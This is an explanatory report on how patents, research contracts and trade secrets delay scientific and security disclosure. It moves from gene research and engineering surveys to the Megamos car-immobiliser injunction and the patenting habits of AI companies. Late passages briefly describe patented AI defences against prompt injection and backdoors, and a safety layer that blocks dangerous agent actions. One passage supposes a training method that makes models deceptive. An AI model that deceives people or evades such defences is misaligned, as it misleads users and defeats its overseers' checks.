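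Sampat and Williams measured each examiner's leniency from decisions on applications that did not involve human genes. An examiner with a grant rate 10 percentage points higher than a colleague's was about 9 points more likely to grant any given application. If patents blocked research, genes whose applications went to lenient examiners should have attracted less of it. They found no important effect of this kind. On their main measure, they could rule out a fall of more than 9% in papers and drug trials, but only a fall of more than 42% in diagnostic tests. The leniency method is therefore useful mainly as a check on the more precise comparison of granted and refused applications.

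These results are hard to reconcile with a 9% to 17% fall in citations, but the studies measured different things. Murray and Stern studied a wide range of biotechnology discoveries when most patent applications were secret, so a patent could surprise other scientists. Sampat and Williams studied only gene sequences, after the patent office had begun to publish applications. The average effect of a gene patent was probably close to zero, and patents on other biological discoveries may have had a modest negative effect.

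### Why contracts did more harm than patents

Celera's contracts and gene patents both required companies to obtain a licence before they sold a product. They differed mainly in who could see and share the data. Patent applicants had to list the exact gene sequence. In the period that Sampat and Williams studied, these sequences went into GenBank, the open database that researchers routinely used, whether or not the patent office granted the patent. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its sequences out of GenBank. Fewer scientists worked with them, and presumably fewer made discoveries that a company could develop.

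Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Sampat and Williams compared genes that were equally public and found that the right to exclude others made little difference, while Williams compared open genes with genes under restricted access and found a substantial loss. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody randomly assigned some genes to open databases. Sampat and Williams cite other research that supports it, including Galasso and Schankerman (2015), which found that later inventors did not cite drug and medical patents more after courts struck them down. That fits the explanation because striking down a patent removes the need for a licence without changing the published description.

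Gene patents may also disclose more useful information than most patents. Patent applicants generally gain by revealing as little as the law allows, and lawyers often write descriptions that engineers find hard to follow. But a gene sequence is itself the information that other researchers need. A patent on an AI security defence would publish a description of the method but not necessarily the code or test data. If a company shared those only under a contract that banned redistribution, its terms would resemble Celera's.

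Companies that can't get patents may protect their discoveries in other ways. Celera had applied for patents on its genes and mostly failed to get them, so it asked a lawyer to design the next best form of protection, a contract. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down Myriad Genetics' patents on human genes, partly because it thought such patents would inhibit future innovation. Sampat and Williams point out that this reasoning assumes the discoveries would otherwise be freely available. After an earlier ruling made many diagnostic methods unpatentable, one law firm advised clients to take a fresh look at trade secrets.

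### What academics said held them up

In *Where Excludability Matters* (2007), John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen report on a survey of 507 academic researchers in the United States, sent out in late 2004. Of these, 414 came from a random sample of people working on genes and proteins, which had a 40% response rate. The other 93 worked on three proteins that companies and universities had patented heavily.

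In the random sample, only 32 of the 381 who answered the question believed that they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent in the previous two years. Most of the 32 asked the owner for permission. Four changed their approach because they had trouble getting access, five were delayed by more than a month, and none abandoned the work. Of the 23 who answered a question about cost, 22 said the owner charged nothing, and the other reported a price of $100 or less.

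Getting materials caused scientists far more trouble than patents did. About three-quarters of the scientists had asked another laboratory for something such as a cell line, a protein or unpublished data, and 19% had not received what they most recently asked for. Refusals by other academics led to about 11 abandoned projects a year for every 100 scientists. The problem may have been growing, since 18% of requests in genomics went unfulfilled in 2003–04, compared with the 10% that Campbell and colleagues found for 1997–99.

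Patents on a material had no clear effect on whether scientists received it, but each additional laboratory competing for the same results reduced the odds of receiving it by about 6%. Drugs were the hardest materials to obtain. Scientists refused requests more often if they published more or received many requests relative to their budget, and slightly more often if they had a history of commercial activity. Geneticists had given similar reasons in the earlier surveys.

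Scientists usually asked for a material because making it would take too long or cost too much. They rarely said that a patent prevented them from making it themselves, except when the material was a drug.

Some suppliers of materials also restricted publication. They asked for a material transfer agreement in 42% of cases, and 30% of those agreements limited what the recipient could publish, so a scientist who accepted the terms could have to delay or change the paper. These limits appeared in 58% of agreements with companies and 18% of agreements with academics. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) also reports that 7% of the scientists had delayed a publication by more than a month in the previous two years to protect its commercial value, and 4% had decided at least once not to publish a result for that reason.

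### Why scientists could ignore patents

Only 5% of the academics regularly checked whether someone had patented what they used. Just 2% had started checking since 2002, when a US court confirmed in *Madey v. Duke* that academic research was not exempt. Warnings from employers had little effect either. Among scientists whose institution had told them to be careful about patents, about 6% checked regularly, compared with 5% of the rest.

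Eisenberg explains the difference between patents and materials by who must act first. A patent owner has to find out that someone is using the invention and then sue. If this is expensive, the owner will not bother with an academic who earns nothing from the work. But a scientist who wants a cell line has to ask for it, and its owner can refuse by not answering the email. High negotiation and enforcement costs therefore protect users of patented knowledge but hurt scientists who need materials.

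If each of the ten owners in the earlier example would refuse a request 5% of the time, a scientist who asks them all has a 40% chance of at least one refusal. If the scientist asks nobody, and each owner has one chance in a thousand of noticing and objecting, the risk of being stopped is about 1%.

Cohen and Walsh similarly distinguish a legal right to exclude people from a practical ability to do so. Suing an academic is expensive, would bring in little money and could lead a court to cancel the patent. It could also damage the owner's goodwill with other scientists, whose help the owner may need later. Academic research can also make a patent more valuable by finding new uses for the invention.

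This arrangement gives scientists a reason to disclose less, because it depends partly on patent owners not knowing what happens in other laboratories. Scientists in the German study said that people infringed patents on research tools "behind locked laboratory doors". Scientists who do this can still publish, but a detailed methods section would reveal to the patent owner what the laboratory had used.

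### Whether patenting changed how scientists share

These surveys led many researchers to conclude that the problem was access to materials, not patents. Lei, Juneja and Wright reject this distinction in *Patents versus patenting* (2009), arguing that universities insist on material transfer agreements largely because they hope to patent and license what their scientists make. They say the pursuit of patents therefore slows exchanges that scientists used to arrange among themselves, even if individual patents stop nobody.

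Their evidence comes from a 2005 survey of agricultural biologists at four American campuses, which 93 people answered (a 25% response rate). Like the biomedical researchers, these biologists paid little attention to patents, and 77 of the 85 who gave usable answers had not checked for patents in the previous five years. Yet most agreed that intellectual property protection of research tools was harming research in their field. Those who had experienced more delays in obtaining materials agreed more strongly.

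An exchange with another academic under a formal agreement typically took four months, and one with a company took six. Over five years, 42% of the scientists had at least one project held up while they waited for a research tool, and the average delay was almost nine months. Many avoided the paperwork by ignoring the rules, and only 21% of the materials they sent to other academics went out under a formal agreement.

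Lei and colleagues also considered whether rivalry could explain the problem. More than half of the scientists said that other people's tools had become harder to get in the previous five years, and 45% said that agreements for tools from academia had become more common, but only 6% thought that scientific competition had increased. Rivalry may well explain why scientists refuse requests, but these answers suggest that it does not explain why access got worse.

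The survey's sample was small, three-quarters of those invited did not reply, and scientists may find it easier to blame administrators than colleagues. Walsh and colleagues also found that scientists were slightly more likely to get a material if the owner asked for an agreement, probably because owners who intend to refuse do not send one. This does not contradict Lei and colleagues, because an owner who asks for an agreement may be willing to share even if the agreement takes four months.

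Their argument also suggests a flaw in the comparison between patented and unpatented materials. If a university demands an agreement for everything because any of it might prove valuable, unpatented materials will be as slow to obtain as patented ones. The comparison would show no effect of patents, even if the university's interest in patents had caused the delay. Lei and colleagues probably have the better explanation for slow paperwork, and Walsh and colleagues have stronger evidence on outright refusals.

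### What the surveys could not test

The surveys mostly asked academics about their own research, but Heller and Eisenberg were also worried about product development. Companies cannot ignore patents as easily as academics can, because a successful product is public and worth suing over. Cohen and Walsh note that patents on genes used in diagnostic tests are an important exception to the finding that patents rarely block academic research. A hospital laboratory that offers such a test is selling a service, and the patent owner can easily find it.

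Eisenberg describes 70 earlier interviews by Walsh, Cohen and Ashish Arora, many with people at drug and biotechnology companies. A company might have to consider hundreds of patents for one product but usually needed licences for only a handful. The interviewers found just one case in which accumulated royalties had ended a project. Companies also worked around patents by changing the invention, moving research abroad, challenging patents in court or using the technology without a licence.

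Such interviews can miss projects that nobody started. Patent lawyers at biotechnology companies said they checked for patents very early and that too many could be a "show stopper". Walsh and colleagues did ask academics about the last project they had considered and dropped. Only 3% said too many patents had been an important reason for dropping it, while 10% mentioned unreasonable terms for materials or other inputs and 62% mentioned lack of funding. But among the few who worked on drugs and other therapies, about 20% said the absence of patents on what they needed had been important in choosing their current project.

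Sampat and Williams do not rely on people's memories, and they include drug trials and diagnostic tests, so their study provides the best evidence on products. But it does not fully test the anticommons argument either. Four companies had filed 88% of the applications in their sample, whereas the argument concerns rights scattered among many owners. Their data also leave out applications filed before late 2000, including many on the gene fragments that had most alarmed Heller and Eisenberg. And if a company gave up on a disease because dozens of patents surrounded it, work would fall equally on genes with granted patents and genes with refused ones, so comparing the two groups would not detect the effect.

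The 93 scientists studying heavily patented proteins worked in conditions closer to those Heller and Eisenberg described. One of the three proteins, epidermal growth factor, had been the subject of more than 760 US patents since 1995. According to Eisenberg, these scientists were much more likely than the random sample to say they needed access to a patent, and more likely to have changed, delayed or abandoned a project because of one, but the numbers were still small. With about 30 academics for each protein, the survey might have detected only a severe problem.

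## Do engineering and computer security show the same pattern?

Patents could be less of an obstacle to disclosure in computer science than in biology. Computer scientists depend mostly on code and data, which anyone with a copy can send in minutes, while biologists often need a mouse or a cell line that only one laboratory can supply. Computer scientists also publish much of their work at conferences instead of in journals. Surveys of engineers and computer scientists have mixed results, and there are far fewer of them than surveys of life scientists.

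### Sharing among computer scientists and engineers

In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, Vogeli and colleagues compared 1,077 life-science doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows at 50 American universities with trainees in computer science and chemical engineering. About half of the life-science trainees (50.8%) said that withholding had slowed their own research, and a third said it had harmed their education. Vogeli and colleagues concluded that the life sciences had more reason to address the problem than the other two fields. One likely explanation is that a computer science student who cannot get an author's program can often write a substitute from the paper's description, while a biology student usually cannot recreate a missing cell line.

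Computer scientists are less open than engineers in at least one respect, which is sharing results before publication. Jerry Thursby and colleagues surveyed 7,103 faculty researchers in nine fields about what they disclose before they publish. Digital Scholarship's *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* reports that in all but two fields, more researchers disclosed results early than did not. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* reports that only about 40% of computer scientists shared results early, compared with 55% of engineers. Computer science was presumably one of the two exceptions. Researchers who shared the least were also the most worried about rivals publishing first.

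These answers are hard to compare across fields because "before publication" covers different lengths of time. A biologist may present a result at a meeting a year before the journal article appears. In much of computer science, the conference paper is the main publication and comes out with the talk, so there is less time and less need to share early. A field can therefore have both little early sharing and short publication delays. Differences in researchers' beliefs about norms, competition and commercialisation accounted for 70% of the variation between fields, but that figure combines all three, so it does not isolate the effect of patents.

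Hong and Walsh found a link between patenting and secrecy among mathematicians and physicists, but not among biologists. About 30% of the biologists had applied for a patent in the previous five years, significantly more than in the other fields, so the result for mathematicians and physicists is based on a small number of patent applicants. Patenting may discourage openness more in fields where few people do it. Or the few who patent in those fields may be unusual in other ways, such as by working on more applied problems.

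Patenting was also uncommon in MIT's mechanical and electrical engineering departments, where one might expect a lot of it. A study published in 2002 found that most of the faculty sampled had never patented anything. They produced far more papers than patents, and most estimated that patents accounted for less than 10% of the knowledge that left their laboratories. The companies that cited MIT's papers were generally not the ones that cited its patents, so a count of patents would miss many of the firms that used the research. If most engineers never file, a rule that requires secrecy before filing can directly delay only a minority of them.

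### Publication bans in German engineering

The most detailed figures on engineering come from a 2008 online survey of German researchers with doctorates. They worked at universities or at non-profit institutes such as those of the Fraunhofer Society, which specialises in applied research. In *Delay and secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole analysed 1,060 complete responses. Of these researchers, 856 had outside funding, including 341 who received some from industry. The survey asked whether outside funding had delayed publication or led to a partial or complete ban on it.

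Among the industry-funded researchers, 9% reported only a delay and 41% reported a partial or complete ban. Among those whose outside funding came entirely from other sources, 7% reported a delay and 7% a ban. Engineers reported by far the most bans. Czarnitzki and colleagues do not list rates by field, but readers can calculate them from the averages they report.

| Field | Industry-funded researchers | Of these, delay only | Of these, partial or complete ban | Partial or complete ban among researchers with other outside funding only |
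|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 129 | 5% | 60% | 31% |
| Natural sciences | 73 | 11% | 40% | 2% |
| Social sciences | 44 | 14% | 34% | 5% |
| Life sciences | 95 | 12% | 20% | 7% |

Industry-funded engineers were three times as likely as industry-funded life scientists to report a ban, and less likely to report only a delay. The American surveys of life scientists mainly covered delays and refused requests, so they might have missed the main form of withholding in engineering. The survey that compared engineers with life scientists does not show separate results for computer scientists.

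Of the 51 engineers without industry funding, 16 also reported a ban, so company money does not seem to explain all of the bans in engineering, though the sample is small. Some of these engineers may have worked for military agencies, which Czarnitzki and colleagues group with companies as sponsors that restrict disclosure, but the survey did not ask for reasons. Engineers also no longer differed significantly from social scientists once the analysis accounted for who obtains outside funding and for researchers' patents, budgets and institutions. Their high rate of bans may come more from the kind of contracts they accept than from the field itself.

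Bans and delays were more common among researchers who got a larger share of their budget from industry. For an average researcher, an increase of ten percentage points in that share raised the predicted chance of a restriction from 25.3% to 29.7%. This could happen even if the funding had no effect, if researchers who do not mind secrecy are more likely to seek company money.

Czarnitzki and colleagues tried to rule this out by using two factors that they expected to affect researchers' industry funding but not otherwise affect their secrecy. These were researchers' gender and their opinion of how transparently the European Union's referees had judged their proposals. The link between industry funding and secrecy remained, but the estimate is unreliable because the two factors predicted funding only weakly (an F-statistic of 5.3, when economists often want at least 10). Gender is also a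 doubtful choice because it may affect secrecy directly, as Hong and Walsh found that men were less secretive than women. The results are good evidence that industry funding and publication bans go together in Germany, but weaker evidence of how far the funding causes the bans.

Industry-funded researchers with a publication ban had filed more patent applications than those with no restriction, an average of 2.1 compared with 0.9, and had published far fewer journal articles, 15 compared with 35. Czarnitzki and colleagues suggest that productive researchers have more bargaining power with sponsors, but the bans themselves may have kept papers out of journals. Like the American surveys, this one counted the researchers affected by restrictions rather than the papers affected.

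### What sponsors' contracts allow

Sponsored research involves more money than licensing. In 2012, American universities received $4.1 billion from industry for research and $2.6 billion from licences, according to Kneller and colleagues. In 2008 they interviewed 90 companies in Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked each to describe an important interaction with a university. About 90% described joint research, and only two described an arrangement that was mainly a licence. The terms of research contracts therefore probably affect more academic work than the terms of patent licences.

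Companies and universities often disagreed about publishing narrow projects but rarely about publishing exploratory ones. A company that pays for a specific answer can usually tell in advance how a competitor would use it, and a security test of one company's product is a very narrow project.

How much control a sponsor can get over publication depends on the country. Most American and Canadian research universities let sponsors delay publication only for a limited time. After a dispute over the findings of one of its researchers, the University of Toronto announced that it would also prohibit contract clauses that let sponsors suppress or censor results. In 2012 the Canadian Association of University Teachers called for a strict 60-day limit on any delay. It also complained that most of the industry agreements it had reviewed contained no specific protection for academic freedom, so a university's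 general policy may not appear in the contract a researcher signs.

Britain's Lambert Agreements, a set of model contracts, include an option that lets the sponsor control publication if it pays the full economic cost of the project. Kneller and colleagues suggest that other countries might copy this. Doing so would stop companies from buying secrecy at a price that taxpayers subsidise, but the results would still be missing from the literature. Japanese rules let companies control most joint inventions exclusively and censor the academic papers.

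Older surveys suggest that contracts commonly go beyond a short wait for a patent filing. Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a 1998 report by Cohen and others in which 53% of American university–industry research centres let companies delay publication and 35% let them delete information before publication. In a French sample of 130 public laboratories, the figures were 55% and 53%. These figures show what companies were allowed to do, which they may never have done. The German bans are stronger evidence of harm because researchers reported that they had happened.

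In 2005, several American IT companies, universities and the Kauffman Foundation proposed the Open Innovation Principles because talks over intellectual property were holding up joint projects. Under these principles, anyone may use a collaboration's software inventions without a licence. This removes the reason to delay a paper for a patent, but a company may still want to keep its own code or data confidential.

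### HID Global's patents and a talk about access cards

In the cases so far, companies restricted research they had paid for. Security researchers often study products without the maker's money or permission, so the maker needs some other legal right to stop them from publishing.

In February 2007, a researcher at the security company IOActive planned to show at the Black Hat conference in Washington that some of HID Global's building access cards could be copied. Shortly before the presentation, HID wrote to IOActive that the work might infringe its patents. IOActive withdrew the presentation and said that it could not afford a lawsuit against a much larger company. HID denied that it had demanded the cancellation.

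The patents gave HID a weak basis for stopping a talk. A patent's text is public, and describing how the invention works does not normally infringe the patent. Building a device for a demonstration might infringe it, and a company that hands out the design could be accused of encouraging others to infringe. Even if IOActive was right, it would have had to pay lawyers to argue these points. HID also knew who was going to speak and when, whereas academic biologists could usually count on patent owners not to notice them.

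A revised version of the talk went ahead that summer, after a delay of about five months. The cards remained in use in the meantime. Keeping the talk off the programme gave building owners little protection, because the patent claim did not fix the cards and other people had already shown that such cards could be copied.

### Volkswagen's injunction against a paper on car security

Volkswagen relied on confidentiality, which gave it a much stronger case. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands, had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, an immobiliser system that prevents a car's engine from starting without the right key. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), the French company Thales created its secret algorithm in the mid-1990s and licensed it to the Swiss chip maker EM Microelectronic. Another supplier,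 Delphi, used EM's chip in immobilisers it sold to Volkswagen and many other car makers.

The researchers told EM in November 2012 and planned to publish at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2013. That gave the chip maker nine months, when the usual allowance for hardware was about six. Volkswagen learned of the paper on 23 May 2013 and went to the High Court in London, which it could do because Garcia by then worked in England. On 25 June, the judge, Colin Birss, granted an interim injunction, which applies until a full trial.

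The dispute was partly about how the researchers had obtained the algorithm. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates by examining it, is normally a lawful way to learn a trade secret. According to a reader's reply to Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013), the question was whether the researchers had reverse engineered the algorithm or got it from a source they should have known was improper. They had worked from a program that they said had been on the internet since 2009.

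Birss weighed the researchers' freedom to publish against the security of millions of cars. The reply also quotes his statement in the judgment that he would not have hesitated to refuse an order meant only to spare Volkswagen embarrassment. The researchers could still say in a redacted paper that they had derived the algorithm and that an attack existed. Birss also criticised them for refusing to remove even one definition, which EM and Delphi had asked them to do at a meeting that June. He called their appeal to responsible (or coordinated) disclosure a "self-justification" for what they had already decided to do.

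Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote the post, had read the judgment and disagreed. He accepted that the judge was not trying to protect Volkswagen's reputation, but thought Volkswagen was. He also argued that if removing the disputed passage could prevent so much harm, the passage must have mattered to readers. The University of Birmingham said it was disappointed that the judgment "did not uphold the defence of academic freedom and public interest", according to Wheels24's *VW locks down car hacking data* (2013). Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, thought the court had misunderstood cryptography. Cryptographers generally design systems to stay secure as long as the key is secret, even if an attacker knows the algorithm.

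Verdult still spoke at the 2013 conference, but without the technical core of the paper. Verdult, Garcia and Ege, in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, published a cryptographic hash of the final version so that they could later prove the paper had existed. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. Scientists used a similar method in the seventeenth century. Galileo, in an example that Hong and Walsh take from the sociologist Robert Merton, announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram. Both methods establish who was first but give other researchers nothing they can use.

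The paper appeared in August 2015, two years late. King and Henderson (2015) wrote in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* that the work remained important and relevant. According to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*, the published version left out only one sentence, which described a component of the chip's calculations.

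If that sentence was what made the paper dangerous, a similar cut in 2013 could have avoided the delay, and the researchers share the blame for refusing to remove anything. Otherwise, the rest of the paper still endangered any unrepaired car in 2015, and the injunction had only postponed the risk. The strongest defence of the order is that it gave the companies two more years to act, and how they used that time matters more to car owners than who was right in 2013.

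They seem to have fixed only part of the problem. In the published paper, which the Dutch law firm SOLV (2015) quotes, the researchers say they understood that the manufacturer had taken measures against some of the attacks in certain badly configured systems. The Next Web (2015), however, said the problem went unfixed during the ban. It contrasted the case with a flaw in BMW's cars, where a researcher's demonstration led the company to issue a patch for more than two million vehicles. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a software update is much easier to deliver than new chips and keys for cars that people already own.

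*Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015), published in the USENIX magazine *;login:*, suggested ways for knowledgeable users to reduce some of the risks without the manufacturer's help. This advice reached the public more than two years after the injunction. Nobody has published a count of the thefts that the injunction prevented or that earlier advice would have prevented, so it is unclear whether the delay made drivers safer.

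### Two disputes that ended sooner

Radboud University had already faced a similar dispute in the Netherlands. In March 2008 its researchers announced serious flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in Dutch public transport cards and London's Oyster card. The chip's maker, NXP Semiconductors, sued to stop them from publishing their paper. According to Communications of the ACM, the Dutch judge ruled that freedom of expression protected the paper and that the researchers had been careful in how they informed NXP. The two courts weighed similar interests and reached opposite results, although the dispute over the Megamos algorithm's origin may explain some of the difference.

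In 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America and others threatened to sue Felten's own group over a paper about technologies that prevent people from copying CDs. The group withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court for the right to publish it, and presented it at USENIX later that year. Felten points out that in both this case and Volkswagen's, the affected companies had known about the paper well in advance but acted late.

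Disputes like these are a poor guide to how often legal rights suppress security research, because people hear mainly about the cases where someone fights back. *Above the Parapets: The Chilling Effect Finally Has Receipts* refers to an interview study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas (2026) on researchers' experience of legal risk. Before that study, the argument that legal risk suppresses research had relied on anecdotes, such as the student who chose a safer topic. In a separate pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, half had received at least one legal threat, but most of those who had received a threat of any kind did not retract or change their work.

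### Why patents matter less in computing and secrecy matters more

Patents have less effect in computing because researchers can publish quickly. A conference can publish a finding within a year of its discovery, and researchers can post a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, as soon as they finish writing. If a technology transfer office takes six months to assess an invention, the paper may already be out and the European patent rights lost. The office could ask everyone to keep quiet, as one office did in synthetic biology, but this is harder to enforce in a department where most people never patent anything.

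Easy copying removes another obstacle to sharing. The geneticists who refused to share after publication mostly blamed the effort involved, and sending a program takes little effort unless the author has to clean it up first. But the supplier of a cell line can decide who gets each sample, while anyone who receives a program can post it online the same day. An owner who wants to keep control of code or data therefore has reason to withhold it, or to release it only under a contract like Celera's.

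Security findings also differ from most discoveries in biology because they concern somebody else's product. A paper about a lock or a chip may reveal a company's secret design, which nobody could claim of a paper about a newly discovered gene. Bambauer and Day conclude in *The Hacker's Aegis* that intellectual property law is a "suppressive rather than a generative" force for this kind of research. The usual defence of patents, that they reward people for disclosing inventions, does not apply to someone who finds a flaw, because they have nothing to patent.

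Trade secrets are more useful than patents for suppressing a security paper because they protect the information itself. HID's patents could at most restrict what people built or used, while Volkswagen's claim covered the algorithm that the researchers wanted to publish. A company that asserts a trade secret in a security case can also argue that publication would endanger its customers. This argument may be sincere and correct, and a judge with only a few weeks before the conference cannot easily tell whether the company is motivated more by commercial interest or by public safety.

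Conference deadlines give companies a further advantage. A journal can print a delayed article in its next issue, but a paper that misses an annual conference may have to wait a year for the next one. A letter or a temporary order can therefore delay publication for far longer than it takes to resolve the dispute. Posting a preprint first would avoid this, since no court can recall every copy from the internet.

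Researchers who follow coordinated disclosure warn the maker before they publish, which gives the maker time to seek an injunction as well as to repair the product. Researchers who publish without warning run less risk of an injunction, but they leave users exposed to a flaw the maker has had no chance to fix. Protecting researchers who give notice would remove this incentive to publish without warning. The terms that AI companies set for outside testers raise the same problem.

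## What do AI companies patent, and has patenting delayed a security finding?

Several leading AI developers apply for very few patents. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reports US application counts for 2025 from the patent data firm IFI Claims. OpenAI had 27 applications, Anthropic had seven, and DeepSeek and xAI had none. Samsung had 682, Google 671 and Microsoft 585. Google is much older than OpenAI and Anthropic and has many more products, so the difference in their attitudes to patenting is smaller than the counts suggest, but a company with seven applications is not patenting most of its research.

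The counts are also out of date because of the 18-month rule. IFI Claims could count only applications that were already public, so its 2025 figures probably describe inventions first filed in 2023 or 2024. In early December 2026, most applications first filed after about June 2025 were still secret, so a company that began patenting its safety research in late 2025 would look the same as one that had never patented any.

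### Why companies patent features and keep training secret

PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (July 2026), an analysis for investors, is the most detailed account of OpenAI's patents. It covers all 69 of the company's patent families, which are groups of filings that protect the same invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 families itself, none before mid-2022, and acquired the other 20 when it bought two start-ups, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. Because OpenAI often files one invention in several ways, PatentVest estimates that the 69 families describe only about 35 distinct inventions.

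Most of OpenAI's own filings cover things that users can see or developers can buy, such as editing one sentence of a document without rewriting the rest, turning text into video, letting an AI agent operate a computer screen, and charging less for repeated input. PatentVest found no patents on model architecture, on the initial training that gives a model general abilities, or on alignment methods, which make a model behave as its developers intend.

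PatentVest attributes this pattern to what competitors can observe. Rivals can study and copy a product feature once it is on sale, so secrecy offers no protection, but a patent might. A training method stays on the company's own computers, so the company can keep it as a trade secret. A patent on it would also be hard to enforce, because OpenAI could not easily tell whether a rival was using the method.

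OpenAI has published some of its best-known work without patenting it. This includes papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and on how models improve as they grow. Those papers are now prior art, so nobody, including OpenAI, can patent what they describe.

OpenAI's filing dates suggest that patents need not delay a release. OpenAI filed its patent application for Canvas, its document editor, three days before releasing the product, and filed four applications for Sora, its video generator, the day before announcing it. These filings were just early enough to keep European patents possible. OpenAI's researchers could also publish a paper within days of filing.

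Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to disclosure than patents. Suppose a safety team finds that a secret training method makes models deceptive in certain situations. A full account of the finding would describe the method and so reveal the secret. Filing for a patent would solve this problem only if the company were willing to give up secrecy in exchange for the patent, and OpenAI's patent portfolio suggests that OpenAI rarely is.

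PatentVest mostly read the descriptions in the patents, not the claims that define what each one covers. So its analysis is a good guide to what OpenAI was working on, but a weaker one to what OpenAI could stop others from doing.

### Anthropic's seven applications and one patent of its own

PatentVest credits Anthropic with about 17 patent families, only about one of which the company filed itself. That patent covers an agent that operates software through its normal interface. Anthropic first filed it in March 2024, launched the feature that October and received the patent in August 2025. Anthropic appears to have bought most of the others. Patent office records name IBM on the oldest, some of which date from 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

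These figures are for patent families, whereas IFI Claims' figure of seven for 2025 is for applications, so they don't necessarily conflict. One family can contain several applications, and a company that buys a family can file further applications within it under its own name. The seven applications could come from one family the company started itself and several it bought. Timing may also contribute to the difference, since in July 2026 PatentVest could see almost nothing first filed after January 2025. Neither Axios nor PatentVest identifies the seven applications, so their exact origin is unclear.

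By either count, patents can have affected only a small part of Anthropic's research, so when Anthropic leaves something out of its publications, it is unlikely to be because the company is waiting to file a patent.

### OpenAI's application on content moderation

PatentVest's finding that OpenAI has patented no alignment method is true only under a narrow definition of alignment. PatentVest's list includes a pending US application on a classifier that flags text that is sexual, hateful, violent or about self-harm. OpenAI also holds a patent on software that removes personal information, and another that includes an automatic check on whether customers' chatbots follow OpenAI's policies. An application on computer-using agents describes a safety layer that reads the agent's stated next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

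These are all defences, and a test showing how one of them fails would be an AI security finding. None of them trains the main model to behave well, which is what researchers usually mean by alignment. Elsewhere in the same analysis, PatentVest is more careful and says there is "almost nothing" on safety and alignment.

The moderation application and a paper by OpenAI staff look like a patent-paper pair, because they describe very similar systems. The paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), describes how the team defined the categories, checked label quality, searched for rare examples and kept the classifier from learning superficial patterns. According to PatentVest, the application covers a training process that repeatedly cleans its own data, and a way to detect when a classifier relies too heavily on a single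 loaded word.

The paper appeared in August 2022. PatentVest does not give the application's filing date, but the publication number, US2024362421A1, shows that the patent office published it in 2024. Under the 18-month rule, OpenAI probably first filed between mid-2022 and mid-2023. The office numbers applications in order through the year, so it probably published this one in the autumn, which would put the first filing in spring 2023. In that case, OpenAI published the paper first and relied on the American grace period, and patenting did not delay the paper.

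OpenAI filed no patent applications before mid-2022, so if it filed first, it did so only shortly before the paper came out. It might still have held the finished paper while lawyers drafted the application, but there is no evidence that it did.

OpenAI was fairly open about the system in other ways. It announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that developers using its models could use the classifier for free, and that it had released the paper and the dataset it used for evaluation. Outsiders could therefore test the classifier and compare their own systems with it.

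### Security companies patent their defences

Companies that sell AI security treat patents differently. According to *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation* (Pearcy, 2025), HiddenLayer, which sells tools for protecting AI models, held 25 granted patents in October 2025. Fourteen cover the protection of language models against prompt injection, data leaks and exposure of personal information. Five cover the integrity of models, such as detecting backdoors, four cover encryption, and two cover monitoring for attacks while a model is running. HiddenLayer also reported 31 international filings and 56 "pending and planned" US applications, some of which it had not yet filed.

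HiddenLayer patents the defences it sells for the same reason that OpenAI patents product features. OpenAI's filters, by contrast, support a product that people buy for other reasons. Pearcy also presents the patents to customers as proof that HiddenLayer has solved problems nobody else has. A young company without OpenAI's computing power or user base may need such evidence more. The patents prove less than Pearcy suggests, because an examiner checks whether a method is new and not obvious but does not test how many attacks it stops.

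Large security companies have applied for such patents too. Prosecution Insights' *Prevention of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* tracks an application that CrowdStrike filed in August 2023. In April 2026 the application was still under examination, and the examiner had rejected it under the rule that excludes abstract ideas. CrowdStrike does not have to keep the invention secret during the examination, because it has already filed.

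Companies may also seek several patents on closely related defences. In another case on Prosecution Insights, an applicant wanted to patent a proxy, a program between the user and the model that checks each prompt for malicious content. The examiner objected that the claims were a broader version of those in an existing patent. Applicants can usually overcome this objection by agreeing that both patents will expire together and stay with the same owner. Someone who checks only the first patent might therefore underestimate what its owner will eventually control.

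### OpenAI's promise not to sue first

OpenAI promised in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents only for defence. The promise does not cover anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, starts a proceeding against it or helps someone else to do so. It also excludes anyone who chooses to "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

*OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by the American law firm MBHB, mainly criticises the last exception. MBHB argues that harm could include competing with OpenAI, criticising it, or selling its customers a model that makes things up. It also argues that a statement on a website does not bind OpenAI as a contract would, that OpenAI can withdraw it at any time, and that a buyer of the patents would probably not have to honour it. MBHB thinks OpenAI gave up little anyway, because it had only 11 granted US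 patents at the time and appeared to protect its models mainly through secrecy.

MBHB's reading of "harm" is the broadest possible, and a court might not accept it. Courts have little experience with patent pledges. The first judgment to analyse whether one is enforceable came from the UK High Court, in a dispute between Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech. Even so, a researcher or small company has to decide whether to rely on the promise before any court has interpreted it, and vague wording makes that difficult.

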